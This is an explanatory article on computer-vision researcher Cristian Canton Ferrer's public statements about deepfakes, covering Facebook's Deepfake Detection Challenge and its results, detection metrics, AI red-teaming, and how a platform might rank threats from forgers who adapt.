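# Cristian Canton Ferrer on deepfakes and synthetic media

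## Who is Cristian Canton Ferrer, and what has he said in public about deepfakes?

Cristian Canton Ferrer (Terrassa, 1980) is a researcher in computer vision, the field concerned with software that interprets images and video. At Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, he led the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest held in 2019 and 2020 for programs that recognise deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. He also ran Facebook's AI Red Team, a group that looked for weaknesses in the company's AI systems by thinking as an attacker would. He later headed Responsible AI at Meta, and in June 2025 he became associate director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national supercomputing institute.

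Canton Ferrer has said little in public about deepfakes, despite his close involvement with the subject. Most of what is on record dates from 2019 and 2020 and consists of a launch-day quotation, some remarks to a magazine and one long slide deck. He also gave a keynote on the subject in 2024, but the only record of it is a two-sentence abstract.

### Career

Canton Ferrer took his doctorate in computer vision at the Technical University of Catalonia in Barcelona. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a speaker's biography, he worked at Vicon in Oxford from 2009 to 2012, applying computer vision to visual effects for film. Vicon's motion-capture systems record actors' movements. From 2012 to 2016 he was at Microsoft Research, in Redmond and in Cambridge.

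He joined Facebook in 2016, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025), but a 2020 WIRED article about his team gives the year as 2017. The Pompeu Fabra biography has his time at Microsoft ending in 2016, which fits the earlier date, though a job change around the new year could explain both. He first worked in Community Integrity, the division that dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media, where he led the computer-vision team. Its main concerns included child safety and terrorism.

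In the same years he helped to organise academic meetings on the subject. A photograph in RSIP Vision's conference newspaper *ECCV 2018 Daily* (2018) shows him and the face-reconstruction researcher Matthias Niessner introducing the first Workshop on Objectionable Content and Misinformation, at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). A year later, according to a caption in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, he organised a workshop on media forensics (establishing whether a picture or video is authentic) at the field's main American conference, with Laura Leal-Taixé as co-organiser. Neither item quotes him.

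The red team came next, though sources disagree on when it started. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center credits him with creating "the industry's first AI Red Team" in 2020, while WIRED puts the start in 2019. A September 2020 post by Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, supports the earlier year. Schroepfer recalled a meeting with the AI Red Team "last Spring" at which they decided to create the Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to Meta's timeline, the company and its partners launched the challenge on 5 September 2019, so the meeting took place no later than that spring. Perhaps the team existed for some months before it had a formal place in the company. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*, from December 2019, gives his title only as "Facebook AI Research Manager".

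Schroepfer described the team's job as "thinking like the bad guys". In *Abuses and misuses of AI*, a slide deck from 2020 or soon after, Canton Ferrer wrote of a "loyal" adversarial mentality, aimed mainly at systems already in production. He left a separate "blue team" to build the defences, a division of labour he borrowed from military and computer-security practice.

According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, he moved to Responsible AI in 2021. There he coordinated Meta's work on fairness, robustness, transparency and governance, increasingly for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request. He also worked on the safety of Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable language models. Sources differ on his title. In *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, a summer-school lecture about Llama 2, Canton (2023) gave it as Head of Responsible AI. Time called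 him engineering lead, and *Cristian Canton*, his biography for the computer-security event RSA Conference, uses both "Director" and "Engineering Head". Whatever his title, he spoke as a Meta manager, which affects how much candour to expect about Meta's own platforms.

He left the platform business for his post in Barcelona, where he succeeded Josep M. Martorell. In an interview published as Ara's *Cristian Canton*, he told the Catalan newspaper that he hoped to turn the institute into an AI centre because its AI work was scattered among separate research areas. He still held the post in 2026, when New European Bauhaus' *Cristian Canton*, a speaker's page for a European Union festival, credited him with overseeing the deployment of the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer.

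### Deepfakes, detection and provenance

The sources use the terms for this subject loosely. "Synthetic media" covers any images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that misrepresent a real person, and in 2019 and 2020 the word usually meant a video with a swapped face. "Manipulated media", the phrase in Canton Ferrer's biographies, is broader than both because it includes edits that need no AI, such as slowing down a video of a politician's speech to make them seem drunk. A computer-generated portrait of somebody who does not exist is synthetic media but, strictly speaking, not a deepfake. Canton Ferrer's slides still cover such portraits alongside face swaps, because the owners of fake social-media accounts had begun to use them as profile pictures.

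The European Science-Media Hub's *Deepfakes, shallowfakes and speech synthesis* (2019) defines a face swap as transposing one person's face onto another body. The technique became notorious through its use in pornography. In outline, software finds the face in each frame of a video, cuts it out, redraws it as somebody else's face with the same expression and head tilt, and blends the result back into the frame. The redrawing is the hard step, and Canton Ferrer sorted the methods for it by how much material the forger needs.

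The methods he called "pairwise" put person A's face on person B's body and require many photographs of both. In a common design, one neural network, the encoder, learns from all the photographs to reduce any face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting. Two other networks, the decoders, learn to rebuild a face from that description, one always as A and the other always as B. To make the swap, the program encodes B's face from a video frame and passes the description to A's decoder, which draws A's face with B's expression.

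"Identity-free" methods need only a few reference photographs of A to put that face on anybody. Many of them rely on generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these, a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each network improves by training against the other. Because identity-free methods need so few pictures, they can be used to target almost anyone with a social-media account, whereas a pairwise swap suits a celebrity with hours of footage online.

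The videos made for the Deepfake Detection Challenge are a harmless example. In *Facebook AI Launches Its Deepfake Detection Challenge*, Strickland (2019) described how paid actors stood in bedrooms, hallways and backyards and talked to a webcam or phone about topics such as junk food and arts education. Facebook's researchers then extracted each person's face and fused it onto another person's head. The actors had agreed to this beforehand, so the company could give the videos to researchers without using anyone's likeness against their will.

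Detection is one of two broad ways to find out whether a file is genuine. It means judging from the content itself, usually with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled real and fake examples and gives each new file a score. A classifier can use clues in the frequency domain, where software breaks a picture down into coarse and fine repeating detail. Image generators can leave regular patterns there that a camera does not. Canton Ferrer showed this example in his slides, taking it from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues whose title describes such images as surprisingly easy to spot "for now".

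In a provenance system, a camera, an editing program or an AI generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it has been changed, so that later tampering can be detected. The best-known example is the standard of the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). ECCV's *1st workshop on critical evaluation of generative models* (2024) introduced the C2PA as an "open standards body for media authenticity". A watermark, a signal that the generator hides in the content for software to read later, can serve some of the same purposes.

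Detectors and signatures fail in different ways. A detector will give a score for any file, including one from a hostile source, but the score may be wrong, especially for a kind of fake that wasn't in its training data. A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, but not that the scene in it is true. A missing signature proves very little, since most genuine pictures never had one and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot.

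### The public record, 2019 to 2026

Canton Ferrer's earliest surviving statement on deepfakes dates from 11 December 2019, when the challenge's main phase began. Facebook quoted him, as the manager leading the project, on why the contest needed a new dataset. He argued that detection depends on large-scale data. Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the same point two days later and quoted his phrase "close-to-reality". WIRED interviewed him about the red team in 2020, and only the quotations in the article survive.

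The 79-slide deck is by far the fullest source, but it doesn't include a date or the name of an event. Its contents give only a rough date. He cites the paper on the challenge's dataset, which appeared in June 2020, and gives his title as Research Manager of Facebook's AI Red Team, a post he had left for Responsible AI by some point in 2021. No recording of the talk appears to be public. Many slides have only a heading and a picture, so the deck gives his conclusions more often than his reasons.

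Schroepfer's September 2020 interview with Canton Ferrer would probably be the most useful source, since the two men had planned the challenge together, but neither a recording nor a transcript seems to remain online. Schroepfer's post about it survives. It refers readers to the interview for "the challenges we overcame" and identifies Canton Ferrer as leader of the AI Red Team. Eurecat's *AI & Big Data Congress stresses the role of professionals*, an undated report from the same period or slightly later, quotes him several times at a congress in Catalonia. He spoke there about attacks on AI systems in general and did not single out deepfakes.

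He returned to the subject before specialist audiences in 2024. The programme of DFAD, a workshop on deepfake analysis, lists him for an untitled half-hour talk in Seattle on 17 June; the Computer Vision Foundation's *2nd Workshop and Challenge on DeepFake Analysis and Detection* (2024) confirms the year. He was also scheduled to give a keynote in Milan at TWYN, a workshop on trustworthy computer vision with a track on deepfake detection, which ECCV's *TWYN* (2024) dates to 30 September. The keynote was titled "Deep Fakes: quo vadis?", Latin for "where are you going?", a phrase he had used for a slide on Responsible AI the year before. The abstract, in TWYN's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, describes a review of manipulated media from deep learning to generative AI, with "pressing issues and future directions", but does not specify them.

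There is even less information about his other appearances. For the 2024 RAIN film festival at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, there is a biography but no session title. The same is true for the RSA Conference, where the year is also missing. The RSA biography lists his employer as Meta, so it dates from after Facebook took that name and before he left in 2025.

| Date | Occasion | Role in which he spoke | What survives |
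|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Launch of the challenge's full dataset | AI Research Manager, Facebook | Short quotation, and a paraphrase in Synced |
| 2020 | WIRED interview | Head of Facebook's AI Red Team | Quotations in the article |
| Mid-2020 or later | Talk, "Abuses and misuses of AI" | Research Manager, AI Red Team | Text of 79 slides; event unknown |
| September 2020 | Interview with Mike Schroepfer | Leader of the AI Red Team | Schroepfer's post about it only |
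| Undated, Facebook period | AI & Big Data Congress, Catalonia | Head of the AI Red Team | Quotations on AI misuse, none on deepfakes |
| September 2023 | Summer-school lecture on Llama 2 | Head of Responsible AI, Meta | Slides, with nothing on deepfakes |
| 17 June 2024 | Keynote, DFAD workshop, Seattle | Head of Responsible AI, Meta | Programme entry |
| 2024 | RAIN film festival, Barcelona | Head of Responsible AI, Meta | Biography |
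| 30 September 2024 | Keynote, "Deep Fakes: quo vadis?", Milan | Head of Responsible AI, Meta | Two-sentence abstract |
| Undated, Meta period | RSA Conference | Director, Responsible AI, Meta | Biography |
| 2025–2026 | Press interviews | Associate director, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Published text; nothing on deepfakes in Ara |

Some of the more memorable lines in these sources are other people's. In the launch post of December 2019, the speaker who compares deepfakes with spam and phishing goes on to introduce Canton Ferrer in the third person. Schroepfer called detection "a constant game of cat and mouse" in September 2020. Canton Ferrer is named as one of several authors on the paper about the challenge's dataset, so he was willing to put his name to what it says, but readers can't tell from it which sentences he wrote.

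## Why did he call deepfake detection unsolved?

In 2020, Canton Ferrer said of deepfake detection that "it's not solved". He based this partly on his view, which he gave to WIRED that year, that researchers had no way to measure their progress and that the 99 percent accuracies they reported were not true.

A detector can reach such a score honestly if its test closely resembles its training data, and the datasets of the time made that likely. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), which Canton Ferrer co-wrote, lists 49 fake videos in one early collection and 640 in another. Celeb-DF, a later collection, had 5,639 but showed only 59 people. When a collection has so few faces, and often only one or two swapping methods, a program can learn its quirks instead of the general signs of forgery. FaceForensics++ was the usual standard before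 Facebook's dataset, according to *KoDF* (2021), a paper on a Korean collection. Yet Dolhansky and colleagues wrote that models trained on sets of that size usually failed on deepfakes from the internet. They also saw a risk of bias when people test a detector on fakes they made themselves.

His remedy was the large, realistic dataset he had argued for at the launch. Facebook also quoted him as wanting it to be "useful, and freely available". He said none existed, so his team had to make one from scratch.

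### How the contest worked

The team began with a trial run in October 2019, releasing about 5,000 videos of 66 actors, made with two face-swap methods. Canton Ferrer and his co-authors signed the accompanying paper, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019), as members of the AI Red Team, which is further evidence that the team existed before 2020. After academic advisers and partners commented on the preview, Facebook adjusted the full dataset and released it that December.

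For the full version, Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors and collected 38.4 days of footage. The actors worked without professional lighting or makeup because the victim of a deepfake may be a private person filmed at home. Facebook used good cameras because anyone can lower a video's resolution afterwards.

Facebook then made most of the swaps with the pairwise design, because most public deepfakes came from software of that kind. This design needs a separate model for each pair of people. Each model took about a day to train on one graphics processor, and the first 857 actors alone could form more than 360,000 pairs, so training a model for every pair would have taken almost 1,000 processor-years. The team therefore matched people who looked alike and trained models for 6,683 pairs. Even so, only 960 of the actors appeared in the dataset.

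To vary the fakes, the team added three methods based on generative adversarial networks and one that warps one person's face to fit another's. The warped faces look obviously wrong in motion, but they could fool a detector that examines one frame at a time. Facebook also swapped the voices in some clips, though the contest did not count those as deepfakes.

The team then altered many of the test clips to imitate what happens to videos online and what a forger might do to confuse a detector. It blurred or compressed them, changed their frame rate, or laid moving text and other people's faces over them. It also put the logos of YouTube channels that publish deepfakes only on genuine videos, to expose programs that had broken the rules by learning from YouTube material.

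| Set | Ten-second clips | Share fake | Actors | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | 486 | No deliberate damage |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 others | Damage, and one swap method absent from training |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | 260 others | Half the clips came from the internet; new filters, such as a dog's face |

Contestants downloaded only the training set. They submitted code that ran on the public test set in a closed environment, and a public leaderboard ranked the results. After the deadline, Facebook ran the final entries on the hidden set to decide the prizes.

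For each clip a program had to give a probability that it was fake, and the organisers scored the answers by log loss:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of clips, *pᵢ* is the program's probability that clip *i* is fake, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the clip is fake and 0 if it is genuine. A lower score is better. A program that gives every clip a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. A probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the sum if the clip is fake, but 4.6 if it is genuine.

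### What the results showed

By the time the challenge closed on 31 March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public test set reached 82.56 percent accuracy. On the hidden set, the winning model, by machine-learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18 percent, and no model reached 70 percent. Facebook's researchers also entered, though they were ineligible for a prize, but their final submission ran into time problems and never appeared on the leaderboard. About 40 percent of the final submissions scored worse than a program that outputs 0.5 for every video.

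Seferbekov's log loss on the hidden set was 0.42798, and *e* raised to the power of −0.42798 is 0.6518, which matches his published accuracy to four digits. Facebook therefore seems to have published the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that his program gave to the right answer, rather than the share of videos it classified correctly. A program that put 0.65 on the right answer every time would score 65 percent on this scale, yet classify every clip correctly. Press reports that the winner was right 65 percent of the time were probably mistaken, and its share of correct calls may well have been higher.

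Seferbekov lost points mainly on the videos from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues give separate log losses for the two halves of the hidden set, and his were 0.198 on the actors' videos and 0.661 on the internet videos, or 82 and 52 percent by the same conversion. He did about as well on unfamiliar actors as the leader of the public test had done, but hardly better on the internet clips than if he had answered 0.5 for every one. NtechLab, a Russian facial-recognition company that came third, had the best score of the top five on the actors (0.170), but its score on the internet clips (0.704) was worse than answering 0.5 throughout.

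This is a failure of generalisation. The programs had learned to recognise the fakes that Facebook made, but much of what they learned did not carry over to fakes from elsewhere. Facebook had also made the genuine clips difficult by including makeup tutorials and paintings. The best model could still rank internet videos moderately well, though its probabilities were far too confident. Given one fake and one genuine internet clip at random, it would score the fake higher about 73 percent of the time.

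The organisers found the result more encouraging than the drop suggests. Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that programs that did well on the public test also tended to do best on the hidden one. Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work in the real world, even on new kinds of fake. Meta's own account of the rankings is less encouraging, since Seferbekov had been fourth on the public leaderboard and the runner-up 37th. This is still consistent with Kahn's report, because 37th out of 2,114 is in the top 2 percent. But a steady ranking only shows that the better programs stay better than the rest, not that they are good enough to use, and they weren't good enough on the internet clips.

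### Rare fakes and false alarms

Even a much better detector would have trouble on a large platform, because genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes. In a hypothetical set of one million videos, 100 of them fake, a detector that is right 65 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 65 fakes and raise false alarms on about 350,000 genuine videos. Only one alarm in roughly 5,400 would be correct. Canton Ferrer did not believe claims of 99 percent accuracy, but even a detector that achieved it would raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching 99 of the fakes.

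Dolhansky and colleagues built this problem into a measure they named weighted precision. Ordinary precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and a test set that is half fake makes it look far too good. Their version multiplies the false alarms to match real traffic:

$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP}$$

*TP* is the number of fakes caught and *FP* the number of false alarms in the test. The factor α is the number of genuine videos per fake in real traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. The illustration has 9,999 genuine videos per fake and a balanced test has one, so α is 9,999. In a test with 100 clips of each kind, the detector would catch 65 fakes and raise 35 false alarms, which gives a weighted precision of about 0.02 percent. Dolhansky and colleagues plotted the contest's results with α at only 100, and precision still fell steeply. They thought that fakes in real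 traffic might be rarer than one in a million, in which case the detector's precision could be even lower than in the illustration.

A platform can reduce the false alarms by acting only on the highest scores. On the internet clips, when Seferbekov's program was set to catch one fake in ten, 98 percent of its alarms were correct. If half of those clips were fake, the same setting in the million-video example would catch 10 of the 100 fakes and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could get through that many videos, but they would never see the other 90 fakes. This lends some support to what Schroepfer told Kahn, that even an imperfect system could reduce reviewers' workload and deter less skilled forgers.

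The contest's organisers ranked entries by log loss rather than weighted precision, because weighted precision can be tiny and noisy and they only needed to put competitors in order. That was a fair way to choose a winner, but the headline percentages were a poor guide to how a detector would perform on Facebook.

### Criticism of the contest

Some of the most useful criticism came from inside the project before it ended. In March 2020, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that helped to launch the challenge, published its recommendations in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. In the report, Leibowicz (2020) called for detection tools to reflect real conditions and to reach journalists and fact-checkers outside the big companies.

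Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) gives the report's arguments in more detail. One was that scoring should account for how rare fakes are, which the organisers did in their analysis but not in their ranking. Another was that knowing a video is synthetic isn't enough to tell whether it deceives anyone. A slowed-down speech can mislead people without any AI, and some generated videos are harmless or informative. The Partnership wanted detectors to pick out material for human review and show non-specialists which part of a picture looked manipulated. It suggested spending some of the prize money on design for that purpose. Contestants had to submit only one probability per clip, so they had no incentive to explain their answers.

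After the results, Meta recommended looking beyond the images to their context and provenance, but still described detection as worth pursuing.

In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* was harsher, finding "few if any unique or actionable insights" in the challenge. It complained that nobody could explain the drop between the two tests, or why none of the winners had used forensic techniques such as checking for the noise pattern of a camera's sensor. Facebook could only guess that such methods don't help with this task or that the contestants didn't use them much.

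Schroepfer argued, in VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*, that a baseline system that worked reasonably well would give people a starting point. Meta also named some practical lessons, such as hiding parts of the face during training, which several of the best entries had done so that the program could not rely on one telltale feature.

The complaint about the unexplained drop was too strong, since the separate scores for actors and internet clips show where the problem occurred, though not exactly what caused it. The dataset also remained in use after the contest. *KoDF*, a paper promoting a rival dataset, called the challenge "highly successful" because it had drawn many researchers into the field, but also found flaws in the challenge's data.

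### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2020 are out of date because the fakes have changed. The contest's videos were real recordings with a different face blended in. Current generators can make an entire scene from a photograph and a written description, so a fake may have no real footage in it and no seam around the face.

The SAFE challenge, a 2025 contest, provides a newer measurement. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues report in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that a dozen teams submitted detectors without seeing any of the test data. Thirteen recent generators made the fakes from frames and descriptions of real videos, so that the real and fake videos would have similar content. The best detector, from the University of Naples Federico II, had a balanced accuracy of 0.86, which is the average of the share of fakes it caught and the share of real videos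 it correctly identified.

Unfamiliar fakes are less of a problem for detectors now than they were for the 2020 entries. One group trained on the fakes of a single generator and still did well on most of the others. The leading teams did worse on the generators that the organisers had left out of the public leaderboard, but their performance did not collapse. They averaged 0.84 on these generators and 0.94 on the rest, using the same measure as above, the chance that a fake scores higher than a genuine clip.

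Ordinary handling of the files did more harm. When Trapeznikov and colleagues processed the clips as people commonly do before sharing them, the winner's balanced accuracy fell to 0.74. Compressing a video again with H.264, one of the most common formats, lowered the leading teams' average on the ranking measure from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming a screen with another camera brought it down to 0.62. Most of the changes were barely visible to a viewer. No detector could keep its false alarms below 1 percent and remain useful, which Trapeznikov and colleagues considered far from adequate for screening the internet. The million-video illustration gives an idea of the distance left:

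| Detector | Fakes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time | 65 | about 350,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Best SAFE entry, processed clips | 66 | about 180,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Best SAFE entry, untouched clips | 84 | about 120,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Right 99% of the time | 99 | about 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Trapeznikov and colleagues made most of their fakes themselves, and fakes that forgers have circulated seem harder to detect. They cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection from 88 websites in 52 languages, on which existing detectors did substantially worse than on older academic tests. But WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, found that detectors can be highly effective on well-structured, high-quality material, such as a fake in which a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaks straight to the camera. Detectors are therefore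 much more useful to an investigator with one good file than to a platform with millions of compressed ones.

Governments have begun taking the measurements that Canton Ferrer found missing in 2020. The British Home Office and its partners scheduled a new Deepfake Detection Challenge, unrelated to Facebook's of the same name, for 5 to 30 January 2026, according to techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*. In the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, ministers reported that more than 350 people had spent four days on scenarios such as election security and identifying victims. They published no accuracy scores with that report, so the event shows official concern but not how well detectors work. A separate British programme to evaluate detectors against fraud, impersonation and sexual images was still under way in February 2026, according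 to the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has benchmarked deepfake detection in identity checks. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reported that the department plans tougher data and named results for the next round.

Hany Farid, one of the best-known specialists in digital forensics, was more pessimistic in 2026. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he no longer trusted his own eyes and that fakes were evading tools he had created. Pastor (2026), in *El mayor experto del mundo en identificar deepfakes tiene un gran problema*, went further and said he was giving up his work for a farm in Vermont. That seems exaggerated, since Dartmouth's staff page *Hany Farid* (2013, since updated) lists him as a professor who returned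 there in 2026. His remarks are good evidence that looking closely no longer works, even for an expert, but weaker evidence about software, which can detect traces that no viewer sees, as the SAFE results on untouched clips show.

Canton Ferrer has no later verdict on record, but "not solved" still holds for screening at platform scale. How badly detectors fall short depends on which videos the platform uses them on. Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The figure is rough, and "fake" may cover more than deepfakes. But if half of the most popular videos were deepfakes, and the best SAFE detector checked only the most popular videos, about 88 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the million-video example.

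## How did he think a platform should prepare for forgers who adapt?

The programs in Facebook's contest did badly on videos from the internet. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) points out that nobody had made these videos to get past a detector. A forger who studies the detector first is harder to catch. Canton Ferrer used manipulated media as the example in his slide deck, which has "prevention vs reaction" in its title, and advised companies to attack their own systems before outsiders do. He said they should then rank the weaknesses they find, deal with the worst, and be ready to react quickly to the ones they missed.

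### Abuse and misuse

Canton Ferrer described abuse as forcing an AI system "to make a calculated mistake". He illustrated this with an experiment in which a program identified a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after researchers added a faint pattern. His other examples include doctored road signs, clothing that hides its wearer from software that detects people, and training data that someone has tampered with.

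In his examples of misuse, a term he did not define, the system works as intended and somebody uses it to do harm. His main example is StyleGAN, a program that generates portraits of people who do not exist. He saw "plenty of potential good uses" for it, such as artwork, virtual characters and changing the smile in a portrait. He also thought its faces were potentially easy to spot from traces such as their frequency patterns. Then he showed three such faces as the profile pictures of fake social-media users named Andrew Waltz, Katie Jones and Matilda Romero.

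A forger can combine misuse and abuse by misusing a generator to make a fake face and abusing a detector to get it onto a platform. In an example that Canton Ferrer took from the researchers Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid, a detector rated a synthetic face 87 percent likely to be fake, but only 1 percent likely after a change too faint to see. Such faces were therefore easy to spot only when nobody tried to hide the traces. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, a paper listed in CVF's *Media Forensics* (2021) with Canton Ferrer as a co-author, found that forgers could also fool leading programs from the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

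### What a red team does

Canton Ferrer traced the red team back to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making somebody a saint. A modern forerunner is the "tenth man rule", which requires one person to challenge a view that everybody else shares. The rule is associated with Israel after the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

Canton Ferrer thought an AI red team should first learn what risks its company faces and which attacks are feasible. It should imagine the worst that abuse or misuse could lead to, with help from experts on every part of the real system. It must then convince the people in charge that this worst case matters, suggest ways to prevent it or limit the damage, and go back to them regularly.

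An event he organised in 2018, before the red team existed, had already shown him the need to convince people. WIRED's *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020) described this "risk-a-thon", in which people from across Facebook competed for three days to find the most striking way to make the company's AI systems fail. One team confused the hate-speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a way to get pornography past Instagram's filters, but Facebook, which owns Instagram, did not consider fixing it an immediate priority. In early 2019, people used the same attack to spread pornography on Instagram.

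"We forecast the future," Canton Ferrer told WIRED. He said the weaknesses had convinced him that Facebook needed to make its AI more robust, and that the forecast had inspired him to do this work full-time. One correct forecast is little evidence that such contests can predict attacks in general. But the episode shows that outsiders could find the same weakness that employees had found in three days, and that finding it first did not help when the company did not act. In the deck's conclusions, he again told his audience to develop a strategy for convincing stakeholders.

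He suggested a risk-a-thon that would test detectors with unfamiliar kinds of deepfake, deliberately added noise, and make-up, scarves and hats. He also proposed "sub-population attacks", using faces with burns, vitiligo or other skin conditions. A detector trained on few such faces may make more mistakes on them. A forger could exploit this, and the detector might also flag a genuine video of someone with vitiligo as fake, so the test can reveal unfair treatment as well as a security weakness.

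Facebook's contest could not by itself prepare a platform for forgers who adapt, because its organisers chose the test videos in advance. In a risk-a-thon, people keep inventing new tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly warns that red teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking. It says that automation can cover more of the risks, but that human participants are still crucial.

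### The Red Queen

Canton Ferrer compared the contest between attackers and defenders to a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is, and twice as fast to get anywhere else. A platform is in the same position if forgers find a way round each new defence.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle in more detail. Canton Ferrer wrote this survey with seven other Facebook researchers, and they said that they were not setting out the company's position. According to the survey, once people learn how a platform removes forbidden content, they adjust their methods to get around it. After a successful round of removals, those who broke the rules by accident tend to stop, while the determined ones become more sophisticated.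 The amount of forbidden content may then rise for some days, so a rise does not prove that the defence was a mistake.

Canton Ferrer sounded more hopeful at the congress in Catalonia, where Eurecat quoted him as saying that the red team stressed Facebook's own systems "to stay ahead of external attackers". The Red Queen comparison suggests that even keeping level with attackers would be a good result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* still supported that view in 2025, concluding that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

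Yet the race between forgers and detectors could end. Leibowicz and colleagues expected synthetic video to eventually become indistinguishable from real footage, at least in the traces that detectors look for. Forgers would then have won that part of the race, and improving detectors faster would not help the defenders.

Many forgers, however, make little effort to adapt. Leibowicz and colleagues invented characters to represent typical users, including a propagandist who relies on consumer apps and a teenager who makes fake videos of his schoolmates. The propagandist could use software that defeats detectors but often doesn't bother. The teenager doesn't mind if the platform removes his video, provided it stays up for a few hours. An imperfect detector may therefore keep working against the propagandist for a long time, while it mainly has to be fast to work against the teenager.

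### Ranking the threats

No company can prepare for everything, so Canton Ferrer ranked threats with a standard formula:

$$\text{AI risk} = \text{severity} \times \text{likelihood}$$

His factors for severity were the company's core metrics, financial loss, leaks of private data, bad publicity, harm to people, and the cost and time of a response. Most of these are harms to the company. Harm to an election would count as harm to people or as bad publicity, although the damage could be far greater to the public than to Facebook. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could discover the attack, how feasible and expensive it is, and how motivated the attackers are.

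The following scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented to show how the formula works:

| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many fake accounts with generated profile faces | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| One convincing fake of a candidate on election eve | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Both threats score 10, but a platform should prepare for them differently. The fake accounts are numerous and no single one matters much, so the platform can miss some without much harm. Besides checking the pictures, it can study how accounts behave and connect to one another, as Halevy and colleagues recommend. This sometimes lets it catch a whole group at once.

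The candidate's video is a single item, and the platform may have only hours to act. Staff need to know in advance who will examine it, who can contact the campaign, and who has the authority to remove it or limit its spread. Halevy and colleagues suggest that a platform review posts again as they become popular, since a hoax may attract disbelieving comments. Their example is 15 such comments after 1,000 views. On election eve, this second review would help limit the spread, but it would come too late for the first thousand viewers.

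The tie between the two threats also depends on the scale. If severity 5 means a thousand times as much harm as severity 2, and likelihoods of 5 and 2 mean chances of 90 and 10 percent, the expected harm from the candidate's video is more than 100 times that from the fake accounts. The scores are useful for starting a discussion about priorities, but multiplying them makes the results look more precise than they are.

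### When the forger reacts

A larger problem is that likelihood depends partly on what the defender does, and the formula doesn't account for this. Suppose Facebook introduces a detector for generated faces, which lowers the likelihood in the first row from 5 to 2 and the risk from 10 to 4. The detector makes one method less feasible, but the owners of the fake accounts are just as motivated to find profile pictures, and they can switch to a newer generator or steal photographs of real people. If most of them switch, the platform has nearly the same problem as before, and its table may have no row for the new method.

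The ranking can also leave an opening, because a company fixes the top threats first and leaves the others for later. That is roughly what happened with the Instagram attack.

Defenders' preparations can also make a threat less likely. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, argued that widespread warnings kept malicious political deepfakes from affecting that election, and that a more active role for social networks also helped. This is hard to prove, because we can't see how the election would have gone without the warnings. But if Meneses is right, a threat that looks unlikely afterward may still have required the preparations. The election was a natural concern for Canton Ferrer's team, which worked on weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference, according to his RSA Conference biography.

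He allowed for some adaptation by forgers, since a red team that returns regularly to the company's managers can revise its scores as attackers change their methods. He also accepted that a platform cannot feasibly prevent every attack, and opened the part of his talk on reaction with the duct-tape repair from the Apollo 17 moon mission. For the most serious threats that remain, he recommended planning in advance how to limit the damage and, where possible, coordinating the response across "multiple surfaces", which presumably meant products such as Facebook and Instagram.

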